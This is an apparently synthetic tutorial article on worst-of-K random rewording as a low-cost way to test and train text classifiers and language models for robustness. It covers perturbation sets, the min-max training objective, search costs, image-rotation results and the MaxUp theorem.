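# Picking the worst of K random rewordings instead of running an adversarial attack on text

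## Why the most damaging rewording of a text is hard to find

A language model is a neural network trained to process and produce text. People use such models to classify documents, answer questions and write. Rewording a text often changes the model's output, even though people expect the output to depend on what the text means. For example, a model can label a film review correctly, then mislabel it after someone swaps two words for synonyms. An adversarial example is an input altered to cause such an error, and an attack is a procedure that looks for one.

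For texts of ordinary length, nobody can be certain of finding the most damaging rewording. If this were possible, a tester could find it for every text in a test set, and a developer could train the model on those rewordings until they did no more harm. A common substitute that takes little compute is worst-of-K, which means drawing K random rewordings, scoring the model on each, and keeping the one on which it does worst.

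Newer models have the problem too. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, stray spaces, padding characters and paraphrases to standard benchmarks. Average accuracy fell by up to about 21%, although 99.8% of the altered questions they checked still held all the crucial information. The size of the drop depended on the kind of change. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst word-level change, such as a typo or altered spacing, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points, while the worst paraphrase lowered it by only 0.4. For GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, the drops were 9.3 and 5.7 points respectively.

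A model can also fail one version of a question and correctly answer close variants of it. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote easy questions in families of four close variants (not strict paraphrases, since an edit could change the right answer) and ran each question six times. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on exactly one of the four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models tested failed the same variant. A tester who tried only the other three would have found few failures.

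### Loss, perturbation set, robust accuracy

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses the sentence "I like to eat lunch in this cafe" to show how word swaps combine. "Like" can become "fancy", "love" or "adore"; "eat" can become "have" or "get"; "lunch" can become "food" or "brunch"; and so on. One combination gives "I love to have brunch in this eatery".

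Suppose a classifier has to decide whether the sentence is positive or negative, and the right answer is positive. The loss is a number that is higher the worse the model does on an input. A usual choice is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer. With made-up probabilities:

| Wording | Probability of "positive" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| I like to eat lunch in this cafe | 0.97 | 0.03 |
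| I love to have brunch in this eatery | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| I like to get food at this cafeteria | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The last wording flips the prediction to negative. (A cruder measure, the zero-one loss, is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so it would not separate the top two rows.)

The perturbation set $S(x)$ contains all the rewordings of a text $x$ that count as keeping its meaning and its correct label. In the example, it contains everything the swap list can produce. A typo rule would give a different set that includes "I like to eat lucnh in this cafe", and a paraphrasing model might add "This cafe is where I like to have lunch". Somebody has to choose the rule, and the value of any claim that a model is robust depends on how good that choice is.

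A model is robust on a text if it answers correctly for every member of the perturbation set. Its robust accuracy is the share of texts on which it is robust. This standard is strict, so the model in the table fails on the sentence even though it answers correctly for two of the three wordings.

Local sensitivity is how much the loss can rise when the input changes slightly. If the cafeteria wording is the worst in the set, the rise is 0.92 − 0.03 = 0.89. A model that is confidently wrong on every wording has low sensitivity but zero robust accuracy.

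### The min-max objective

Adversarial training means training a model on damaging versions of its inputs, made anew as the model changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses. They wrote it for images. For text it becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

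where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), $x$ for a text, $y$ for its correct label, $D$ for the distribution the examples come from and $L$ for the loss. It reads most easily from the inside out. For each text, find the rewording on which the current model does worst. Average those worst losses over all texts. Then choose the weights that make this average as small as possible.

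The attack solves the inner maximization by finding the most damaging wording, and training solves the outer minimization by adjusting the model's weights to reduce the loss on that wording. In practice the two steps alternate, because a different wording may be the worst one after the weights change. Testing a finished model requires only the inner maximization, which is the difficult step for text.

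### What works on pixels and fails on words

An image is a grid of numbers, and each of them can move a little. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to those numbers raises the loss fastest, so an attacker can simply climb. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeats one step:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big)$$

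Here $\delta$ is the change made to the image so far and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection pulls $\delta$ back whenever it exceeds the permitted size. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) mostly let each colour value change by at most 8/255 of its range, which a viewer will hardly notice, and took ten steps per training image.

Gradient ascent on the loss works surprisingly well on images. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. One run was therefore about as good as another, although they could not rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss.

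Searching with a gradient relies on small changes, but words cannot be changed by small amounts; there is no word a hundredth of the way from "cafe" to "eatery". The model does turn each token (a word or a fragment of one) into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and the loss has a gradient with respect to that vector. But a small step from one token's embedding does not reach another token's. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked with embedding changes of 0.001 to 0.002 in a small model, which they put at 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest token swap. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports that mapping each shifted embedding back to its closest token gave the original tokens again, even though the shifts had changed the model's internal representation considerably. Such shifts can be useful in training,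 but they do not correspond to any new text that someone could type.

An early fix, in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018), was to let embeddings move only towards existing words, so that a person could read the shift as a substitution. But an embedding can move towards a word without reaching it. If the attacker makes the full substitution, the gradient may no longer be a good guide, because it describes only the immediate surroundings of the starting point and, as Lei and colleagues note, the embeddings of two synonyms need not be close together. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) concluded that the gradient-based training used in vision does not extend to word swaps. That is probably too strong, since a gradient can still suggest which swaps to try first, but they are right that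 an attacker can't find the most damaging rewording just by following the gradient.

The most damaging rewording is also hard to find because there is no agreed measure of a slight change to a text. For images, a limit on pixel change is enough. For text, counting changed words doesn't work, because replacing "like" with "hate" reverses the meaning with one word, and a good paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the meaning. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) measures closeness with a second embedding model, and counts a paraphrase as near if this reference model places it near the original. This definition is only as good as the reference model's representation of meaning. It also leaves the space of texts discrete, with no derivative to take, so the paper has to build a continuous approximation around each text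 before using calculus. Much of the work on word swaps lists the allowed swaps instead of measuring distance, which makes the search for the worst wording a combinatorial problem.

### Counting the versions

If each of $n$ words has $s$ synonyms, each word has $s+1$ options, counting the original, and the text has $(s+1)^n$ versions. If some words have more options than others, the number of versions is the product of the options for each word. In the cafe sentence, two of the eight words cannot change, and the swap list for the other six gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 1,296 versions.

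Longer texts are hopeless to enumerate. Jia and colleagues counted a median of $10^{31}$ versions for film reviews from the IMDB dataset, and $10^{271}$ for the largest. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, used stricter rules, dropping any synonym that changed the part of speech, made the text much less probable or shifted its meaning too far. They estimated sizes for three datasets:

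| Dataset | Words per text | Replaceable words | Synonyms for each | Estimated versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 8.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 27.7 |
| BoolQ (passages with yes/no questions) | 97.7 | 38.7 | 3.6 | 3.64 × 10²⁵ |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 242.4 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 2.27 × 10⁶⁴ |

These estimates roughly match $(s+1)^n$ calculated from the averages, so they describe a text of average length. They also seem to leave out Ivgi and Berant's limit that an attack may replace at most 10% of the words. With that limit, the same averages give about 7 versions for SST-2, somewhat over $10^{14}$ for BoolQ and about $10^{37}$ for IMDB. A tester can therefore score every version of a short sentence like those in SST-2, but scoring every version of an average IMDB review would still take around $10^{23}$ years at a million versions a second.

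The search is hard because the effect of one swap can depend on the other words, not just because there are many versions. If each swap raised the loss by a fixed amount regardless of the other words, a tester could try the 14 single swaps in the cafe sentence one at a time, keep the worst replacement for each word, and have the worst of all 1,296 versions. But in a real model, "get" may be harmless beside "lunch" and damaging beside "food", and then testing single swaps no longer reveals the worst combination.

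Lei and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, even for some classifiers with a simple, convex form. They showed that a fast method for finding the best set of swaps would also solve subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up exactly to a target. No known method solves subset sum quickly for every list. The proof concerns the worst case, and the problem can be easier for particular models. For two kinds of network far simpler than a current language model, they also proved that swaps have diminishing returns, meaning that each one adds less the more swaps are already in place. Under that condition, adding the most damaging swap at each step achieves at least $1-1/e$, about 63%, of the best possible result.

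### Why a search gives only an upper bound

Since nobody can score all of $S(x)$ for a long text, every practical search scores some part of it, $T$. The worst loss in a part cannot exceed the worst loss in the whole:

$$\max_{x' \in T} L(\theta, x', y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)$$

One wrong answer proves that the model is not robust on that text. Any number of right answers, short of all of them, leaves the question open. If a search breaks the model on 30 texts out of 100, robust accuracy is at most 70%, and it could be far lower. (This assumes that every candidate, meaning every rewording the search tried, really keeps the correct label.)

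Measured robustness can depend heavily on how the search is done. Ivgi and Berant attacked one kind of model on IMDB reviews, allowing each search to run the model up to 2,000 times per review. The model's ordinary accuracy was 93.4%. Its robust accuracy was 73.1% under random search and 49.9% under a search guided by earlier scores. It fell to 41.2% when they counted a review as lost if either the guided search or an older attack called TextFooler succeeded. The allowed rewordings were the same throughout, so the differences came from the effort and method of the search. The true robust accuracy may be lower still.

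Jia and colleagues compute a loss that no permitted version of the text can exceed. They draw a box around the embeddings of all the permitted replacements for each word and pass these boxes through the network layer by layer. If the model's answer would still be right at that loss, the model is certainly robust on the text. *SAFER* (2020) explains that without a shortcut like this, a proof would have to examine every candidate sentence. But the boxes also contain many points that match no word, so a text can fail the test even though the model is robust on it. According to Ivgi and Berant, the bounds become too loose to be practical in transformers, the many-layered design behind today's language models. For those models, the upper bound on robust accuracy from a search is often the only number available.

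### What a search can see

How well a search works depends partly on how much access it has to the model. A forward pass runs the model once on an input and produces its outputs. A backward pass then computes gradients, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass and requires access to the weights.

An outsider testing a commercial model usually sees only its outputs. The tester can compute a loss for each candidate rewording if the service returns probabilities, but learns only whether the answer was right if it returns just an answer. Mądry and colleagues call attacks of this kind "zero order", because the attacker can evaluate chosen inputs but gets no gradient. Developers, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, can also compute the gradient.

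Searches for damaging text differ in how they choose the next candidate. A random search, such as worst-of-K, ignores how earlier candidates scored. A query-guided search uses the model's outputs on earlier candidates to pick later ones, for example by keeping the most damaging swap so far and building on it. A gradient-guided attack also computes the model's gradient and uses it to choose which words or tokens to try.

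## The worst-of-K procedure, step by step

For a text x with correct label y, worst-of-K fits in a few lines:

```
worst_of_K(model, x, y, K):
    worst_text, worst_loss = none, -infinity
    repeat until K candidates have passed the filter:
        c = generator(x)              # one random rewording
        if c fails the filter: discard it and draw again
        loss = L(model, c, y)         # one forward pass
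        if loss > worst_loss:
            worst_text, worst_loss = c, loss
    return worst_text, worst_loss
```

Because no candidate depends on an earlier score, all K forward passes can run at once. A guided search has to wait for each round of scores before it can pick what to try next. (Real code also needs a cap on the number of draws, or it will loop forever on a text with no acceptable rewording.)

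### Generators

The simplest generator is a synonym table. In *Towards Textual Data Augmentation for Neural Networks*, Jungiewicz and Smywiński-Pohl (2019) made copies by swapping in synonyms and trained on the copy with the highest current loss, an idea they took from work on images. They tried two sources of synonyms, Thesaurus.com and WordNet (a database that groups English words by meaning), and Thesaurus.com generally gave the better classifier. A synonym table changes single words but not sentence structure. It adds little time, since looking up a word is much faster than running the model.

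"Random" can mean several things here. If the generator picks uniformly among all 1,296 versions of the cafe sentence, it will change about four of the six replaceable words on average. A generator that changes only one or two randomly chosen words produces much lighter edits from the same table. Both methods are worst-of-K, but they search different parts of the perturbation set.

Typo and formatting rules change characters, spaces and punctuation. *NL-Augmenter*, by Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, collects 117 ways of transforming a text, many of them of this sort. One turns "John likes expensive Italian pizzas" into "Jo4n lik3s 3xpensiv3 1talian pizzas". A person can still read that, but the familiar words have become unfamiliar tokens. On a model that classifies IMDB reviews, two character-level transformations lowered accuracy by an average of 26 points, while 25 transformations that changed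 words lowered it by an average of 2.4 points. Two transformations are a small sample and the model is old, but Romanou and colleagues also found that typos and spacing did more damage than paraphrases for Claude Opus 4.5.

Back-translation means translating a text into another language and back. Kamalloo, Rezagholizadeh and Ghodsi (2022), in *When Chosen Wisely, More Data Is What You Need*, went through German and sampled the words at random in both directions so that repeated runs gave different results. This can change vocabulary and word order together, but the user has little control over the changes. Kamalloo and colleagues also tried hiding 15% of the tokens and having BERT, a model trained to predict missing words, fill the gaps. The new words usually fit the sentence but can change its meaning. In an example from *Reweighting Augmented Samples by Minimizing the Maximal Expected Loss*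 (Yi, Hou and colleagues, 2021), "She" is hidden in "She is my daughter", and BERT's top five suggestions include "He".

A paraphrasing model, today usually a large language model given instructions, can change anything, including words, order, tone and sentence breaks. It is the most flexible generator and the hardest to constrain. It is also slow because it writes each candidate token by token, which can easily take longer than scoring the result. Worst-of-K can only select from the candidates it is given, and a paraphrasing model may not produce the wordings that cause errors. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) points out that existing methods mostly construct paraphrases to preserve meaning and add variety, without targeting those wordings.

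### The filter for meaning

Since generators make mistakes, most pipelines check the candidates. Ivgi and Berant checked each single-word swap in advance against their rules on part of speech, probability and meaning, then allowed any combination of the swaps that passed. That saves a lot of checking, but two swaps that each preserve the meaning could still change it together.

Free paraphrases have no list of swaps to check, so people now often use language models as judges. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite 285 prompts once each, under instructions to keep every number, object and option and to add no new hazards or moral rules. Two other models then compared each rewrite with its original. Of the 285 prompts, 262 remained after this check, and the researchers read 50 of the paraphrases and found no change of meaning. The filter was careful, but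 the search covered only one rewrite per prompt, so the paper limits its finding to the rewrites it tested.

In practice, the generator and filter together define the perturbation set. An overly strict filter can miss real failures by removing the valid rewordings that cause them. A loose filter lets through invalid rewordings, and choosing the rewording with the highest loss tends to favour these.

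### Choosing K, scoring and selecting

K has no standard value. *MaxUp* (Gong, Ren and colleagues, 2020), which tested a training method on images and text, used K = 4 for its main image experiments. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) used 10. Ivgi and Berant used 1,000 in training, which made training very slow, and 2,000 in testing. Testers can generally use a larger K than developers, because a tester searches each text only once, while a developer has to repeat the search every time the text comes up in training.

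The usual score is the loss on the correct label. A tester who sees only the model's answers has to use the zero-one loss, and can stop the search at the first wrong answer. A developer without labels can instead score each rewording by the difference between the model's prediction on it and its prediction on the original, which is one of the scores that Kamalloo and colleagues propose.

The procedure then keeps the candidate with the highest score. Adding the original text to the pool is worth the extra forward pass, because it ensures that the worst score is never better than the original's.

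### An example with K = 4

Suppose the generator draws these four versions of the cafe sentence, whose correct label is "positive". The probabilities are again made up.

| Candidate | Probability of "positive" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| I love to have brunch in this eatery | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| I like to get lunch at this eatery | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| I love to eat food in this cafeteria | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| I like to have lunch at this cafe | 0.95 | 0.05 |

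Worst-of-4 keeps the third rewording, with a loss of 0.60. The model still labels it positive, so the search has found no error. But the perturbation set also contains "I like to get food at this cafeteria", with a loss of 0.92, which the model gets wrong. Four uniform draws have about a 0.3% chance of including that sentence.

### Testing a model and training one

A tester repeats the search for every text in a test set, and can then report the average of the worst scores or the share of texts on which the model got every candidate right. That share is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

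Testers also use random rewordings to measure typical rather than worst-case performance. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models' scores on original benchmark questions with the spread of their scores on paraphrases, and found that most models did worse on the paraphrases. It ranked the models by their median paraphrased score. In the cafe example, the average loss is 0.24 and the worst is 0.60, so a reader needs to know which of the two a test reports.

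In training, the developer runs the same search and then updates the weights on the worst copy alone. This looks like throwing away most of the work, but it follows directly from the objective. If $x_1, \dots, x_K$ are the candidates and $x_{i^*}$ is the one with the highest loss, then

$$\nabla_\theta \max_i L(\theta, x_i, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_{i^*}, y)$$

This is because a very small change in the weights moves all four losses in the example only a little. The third stays far above the runner-up (0.60 against 0.21), so the maximum changes exactly as the third loss does. If two copies tie for worst, the gradient of the maximum may not exist, but exact ties are rare and the code can pick either copy. After the update, the developer draws new candidates for the next step.

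Each text needs K forward passes but only one backward pass. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, an ordinary training step takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes and a worst-of-K step takes K + 2. This is twice as much computation at K = 4 and four times as much at K = 10. Gong and colleagues say their method adds no significant overhead, which seems to understate a doubling of the computation. Engstrom and colleagues put the increase at roughly sixfold for K = 10, which fits if a backward pass counts as only one forward pass.

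### Four procedures that are easy to confuse

Several training methods use random copies of each text, and the names of these methods sometimes vary between papers. The compute figures below are in forward passes per text per training step and exclude the compute needed to generate the copies.

| Procedure | What updates the weights | Which model scores the copies | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random augmentation | One random copy | None | 3 |
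| Averaging over K copies | All K copies equally | None | 3K |
| Worst-of-K on the current model | The worst of K copies | The model at that step | K + 2 |
| Worst-of-K on a fixed model | A stored copy, the worst of K | An earlier, finished model | 3, plus K once beforehand |

Random augmentation and averaging both minimize the average loss over the generator's rewordings. Averaging only makes the gradient estimate steadier, and it takes K times the compute. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, describes mixing several paraphrases of each prompt into training as a common way to make language models less sensitive to wording. This is still random augmentation, because nothing selects the worst paraphrase.

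Using the current model to pick the worst of K random rewordings changes the training goal to a low loss on that worst rewording. Gong and colleagues prove that this goal penalises a steep loss in a way that averaging does not. With K = 1 there is nothing to select, so the method is the same as random augmentation.

When the search uses a fixed model, the developer trains that model, searches once for its worst rewordings, adds them to the data and trains a new model. Ivgi and Berant call this offline augmentation and describe it as the common practice in earlier work on text. The stored rewordings hurt the old model's performance but may have little effect on the new one's, so this is not adversarial training in the sense of the min-max objective.

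There are hybrids too. Kamalloo and colleagues write 8 or 12 rewordings of each text before training starts, then let the current model choose the worst one or two from this pool at each step. The candidates are old but the selection is up to date, and the slow generator runs only once. Training on the selected copy was about 50% faster than training on all eight. Yi and colleagues replace the hard choice of one copy with weights:

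$$w_i = \frac{e^{L_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\lambda}}$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on copy $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how evenly the weights spread, from worst-of-K when it is very small to plain averaging when it is very large. In the cafe example, the third candidate gets 35% of the weight at $\lambda = 1$ and 77% at $\lambda = 0.2$. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, still pick the single worst copy but add a penalty when the model's outputs on the original and that copy differ.

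*Same Question, Different Words* (2025) also trains against bad paraphrases, but it doesn't sample any during training. It searches for a damaging shift in the model's internal representation of the prompt, then trains the model to answer well despite that shift. Because this replaces the search over wordings with a continuous search, it is not a form of worst-of-K.

### The precedent from images

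The name "worst-of-k" and the clearest measurements of the procedure come from Engstrom and colleagues, who studied whether small rotations and shifts fool image classifiers. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's size in each direction, so each transformation has just three parameters: the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift.

This made it possible to check the search against something close to the true worst case. They tried every combination of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, a grid of 775 transformations per image. In a follow-up, *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) tried a grid of 7,500 on some of their models and found accuracy only slightly lower than with 775.

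Engstrom and colleagues compared the grid with worst-of-10 and with a gradient search, which started from a random transformation and took 200 steps uphill on the loss. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs in many more categories). For classifiers with ordinary training, accuracy in percent was:

| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
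|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random transformation | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient search | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Worst on the grid | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as a single random transformation. Ten random draws lowered it far more, with a small fraction of the computation. Gradient steps did poorly because of the shape of the loss. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted it against angle and shift, they saw many low peaks, where an uphill search gets stuck, and on MNIST large flat regions where the gradient gives no direction. The angles that fooled a classifier were often separated by harmless ones. Cropping at the edges did not explain the failures, because accuracy under grid search was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet with enough black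 padding to keep the whole picture in view.

Worst-of-10 was still far from the true worst case. It left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 20.1%, although the grid showed that the classifier was robust on at most 2.8% of the images.

They then trained classifiers in different ways and measured accuracy on the grid again:

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |
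| Random augmentation | 95.8 | 58.9 | 32.9 |
| Worst-of-10 | 97.3 | 69.2 | 52.8 |

The paper's introduction says that random augmentation gives only a marginal gain on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It added 1.5 points on ImageNet but 56 on CIFAR-10, so the claim is right only for ImageNet. Worst-of-10 training did better than random augmentation on all three datasets, by the widest margin on ImageNet. Random augmentation also cut ImageNet accuracy on unchanged images from 76.0% to 66.0%, while worst-of-10 training left it at 76.1%. Taking a majority vote over several random transformations of each image at test time raised the grid accuracy of the worst-of-10 models to 77.3% on CIFAR-10 and 56.5% on ImageNet.

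Yang and colleagues found, however, that gradient steps on the angle and shifts worked well in training, even though they make a poor attack. With the same penalty for inconsistent outputs, a model trained on five gradient steps reached 77.8% grid accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 75.9% for worst-of-10. Raising K to 20 helped only slightly and took about three times as long. Random augmentation with the penalty reached 73.5%, slightly better than worst-of-10 without it (71.2%). Some of worst-of-10's gain over plain random augmentation could therefore be had with less computation.

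Rotation still causes errors in much newer systems. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested models that take both images and text, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on recognising rotated characters, and all of them often failed. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model, recognised only 14% of rotated handwritten English letters.

### How far the comparison with text goes

Worst-of-K is attractive for both rotations and rewordings for the same reasons. A simple rule produces variants that people treat as equivalent, a tester can score any variant with one forward pass, and following the gradient does not reliably lead to the worst one.

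The image problem has only three parameters, so a grid of 775 points comes close to finding the worst case. An average IMDB review has about 97 replaceable words, and no comparable search exists for a text that long, so a tester cannot measure how far worst-of-10 fell short. Rewording a text is also more likely to change the right answer than tilting an image is, since a photograph of a dog tilted by 20 degrees still shows a dog.

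The gradient also fails for different reasons with images and text. With rotations, every point along the search is a real image, but the search stops at a low local maximum. Engstrom and colleagues suspect this is partly because rotations have so few parameters, which leaves few directions in which to escape. With text there are many directions, but the search leads to embeddings that match no words, although an attacker can still use the gradient to choose which swaps to try. So while the image results show that a few random draws can beat a gradient search, they are weak evidence that the same will happen with text.

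## Why the worst of K samples measures local sensitivity

When the candidates are small random steps away from an input, the worst-of-K loss equals, on average, the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the gradient's length, which measures local sensitivity. Gong and colleagues proved this for MaxUp, their method of training on the worst of K random copies. The proof concerns vectors and Gaussian noise, so only part of it applies to rewordings.

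### The MaxUp theorem, line by line

Let $x$ be an input of $d$ numbers, such as an image or an embedding, and let $x_i = x + z_i$ be K noisy copies of it. Each coordinate of each $z_i$ is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The model's weights and the correct label stay fixed, so the loss depends only on the input and can be written $L(x)$. Let $g$ be its gradient at $x$.

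The clean loss $L(x)$ is the same for every copy, so it comes out of the maximum:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i L(x_i)\Big] = L(x) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i \big(L(x_i) - L(x)\big)\Big]$$

Close to $x$, a smooth loss is nearly a straight line. A first-order Taylor expansion gives $L(x+z) - L(x) = g \cdot z$ plus an error of order $\|z\|^2$, where $g \cdot z$ multiplies each coordinate of the step by the slope in that coordinate and adds the results. Replacing every true rise by its straight-line version changes the maximum by no more than the largest of the K errors, so

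$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i L(x_i)\Big] = L(x) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i\, g \cdot z_i\Big] + O(\sigma^2)$$

Now $g \cdot z_i$ is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, which makes it normal too. Its mean is zero and its variance is $\sigma^2(g_1^2 + \dots + g_d^2) = \sigma^2\|g\|^2$. The $d$ dimensions have collapsed into one, and each $g \cdot z_i$ is simply $\sigma\|g\|$ times a standard normal draw. If $a_K$ is the expected maximum of K such draws, then

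$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i L(x_i)\Big] = L(x) + \sigma\, a_K \|g\| + O(\sigma^2)$$

This is the theorem, in which Gong and colleagues write $c$ for the constant $\sigma a_K$ and show that it grows in proportion to $\sigma\sqrt{\log K}$. All logarithms here are natural.

In the straight-line approximation, a step of length $r$ raises the loss most when it points along the gradient, and the increase is then $r\|g\|$. The extra loss that worst-of-K finds is therefore proportional to the local sensitivity, and finding it takes only forward passes.

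But the $O(\sigma^2)$ term can be large. Its average for one copy is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2$ times the sum of the loss's curvatures in all $d$ directions. With 768 dimensions and the same curvature $h$ in each, that comes to $384\,h\sigma^2$, so the noise may have to be very small before the slope dominates. A tester can measure the slope better by subtracting the noisy copies' average loss, rather than the clean loss, from the worst loss, because the average contains the same curvature term.

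### Why averaging cancels the slope

Averaging the K copies gives a different result:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_i L(x_i)\Big] = L(x) + g \cdot \mathbb{E}[z] + O(\sigma^2) = L(x) + O(\sigma^2)$$

The middle term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. This only requires the copies to be centred on $x$, so the noise doesn't have to be normally distributed, and a larger K makes no difference.

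Suppose the clean loss is 1.0, and a random step in one dimension is equally likely to raise it to 1.2 or lower it to 0.8. The increases and decreases cancel, so the average loss is 1.0, the same as where the loss is flat. But with two independent copies, at least one has the higher loss three times out of four, so the worst loss averages 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.1, compared with 1.0 where the loss is flat.

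Training on the worst copy therefore penalises a steep loss to first order, while training on the average does not. Averaging still penalises upward curvature through the $\sigma^2$ term. Where the gradient is zero, the first-order penalty vanishes, and both methods respond only to curvature and higher-order effects.

### How slowly the expected maximum grows

*Representative Action Selection* has a short proof that $a_K$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{2\log K}$; the full title is *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025). For normal variables $X_i$ with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and any $\delta > 0$,

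$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i X_i\big] \le \frac{1}{\delta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\delta \max_i X_i}\big] \le \frac{1}{\delta}\log \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\delta X_i}\big] = \frac{\log K}{\delta} + \frac{\sigma^2\delta}{2}$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality (the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average). The second holds because the largest of K positive numbers cannot exceed their sum, and the last holds because $e^{\delta X}$ has mean $e^{\sigma^2\delta^2/2}$ when $X$ is normal. Setting $\delta = \sqrt{2\log K}/\sigma$ gives the bound $\sigma\sqrt{2\log K}$. The proof doesn't assume independence, so the bound also holds for correlated copies.

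For independent draws, there is also a lower bound of about $0.68\,\sigma\sqrt{\log K}$, which the same paper takes from a note by Kamath. This bound is exact at K = 2. Gong and colleagues cite the same note for a looser bound, with a constant of 0.23.

Exact formulas exist only for small K. Michelen (2019), in *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls in a Bin*, lists them for K = 2 to 5. At K = 2 the answer is $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, about 0.56, and at K = 4 it is $3\pi^{-3/2}\arccos(-1/3)$, about 1.03. For larger K, a computer can evaluate the integral

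$$a_K = K\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the probability of a draw below $x$. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, used it to show how poor the popular shortcut $a_K \approx \sqrt{2\log K}$ is. At K = 50 the shortcut gives 2.80 and the true value is 2.25. They recommend dropping it unless the sample is "fantastically large".

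The table *Expected values of normal order statistics* gives $a_K$ as 1.03 for K = 4 and 1.54 for K = 10. The web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.51 for K = 100. For K = 1,000, the formula $(0.2069\log\log K + 0.942)^4$ from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives 3.24. Four copies therefore achieve about a third of the first-order gain of a thousand. Going from 10 to 100 copies adds 0.97 to $a_K$, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73, while each step takes ten times as many forward passes.

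### Random steps against a step along the gradient

A noise vector in $d$ dimensions has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. A step of that length along the gradient would raise the loss by $\sigma\sqrt{d}\,\|g\|$ in the straight-line approximation, so worst-of-K recovers a share $a_K/\sqrt{d}$ of this linear worst case. BERT's standard version represents each token with 768 numbers, and $\sqrt{768}$ is about 27.7:

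| K | Expected maximum $a_K$ | Share of the linear worst case in 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 3.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 9.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 11.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 17.5% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.09 | 22.0% |

Getting halfway to the linear worst case would take about $10^{43}$ copies. In many dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so each step moves only slightly along it.

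Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.97, for a loss of 0.03, with $\|g\| = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.01$. Worst-of-10 raises the expected loss to about 0.06, which corresponds to a probability of 0.94. A step of the same length along the gradient raises the loss to 0.58 and cuts the probability to 0.56. Both increases in loss measure the same sensitivity, but the worst-of-10 result makes the model look much safer.

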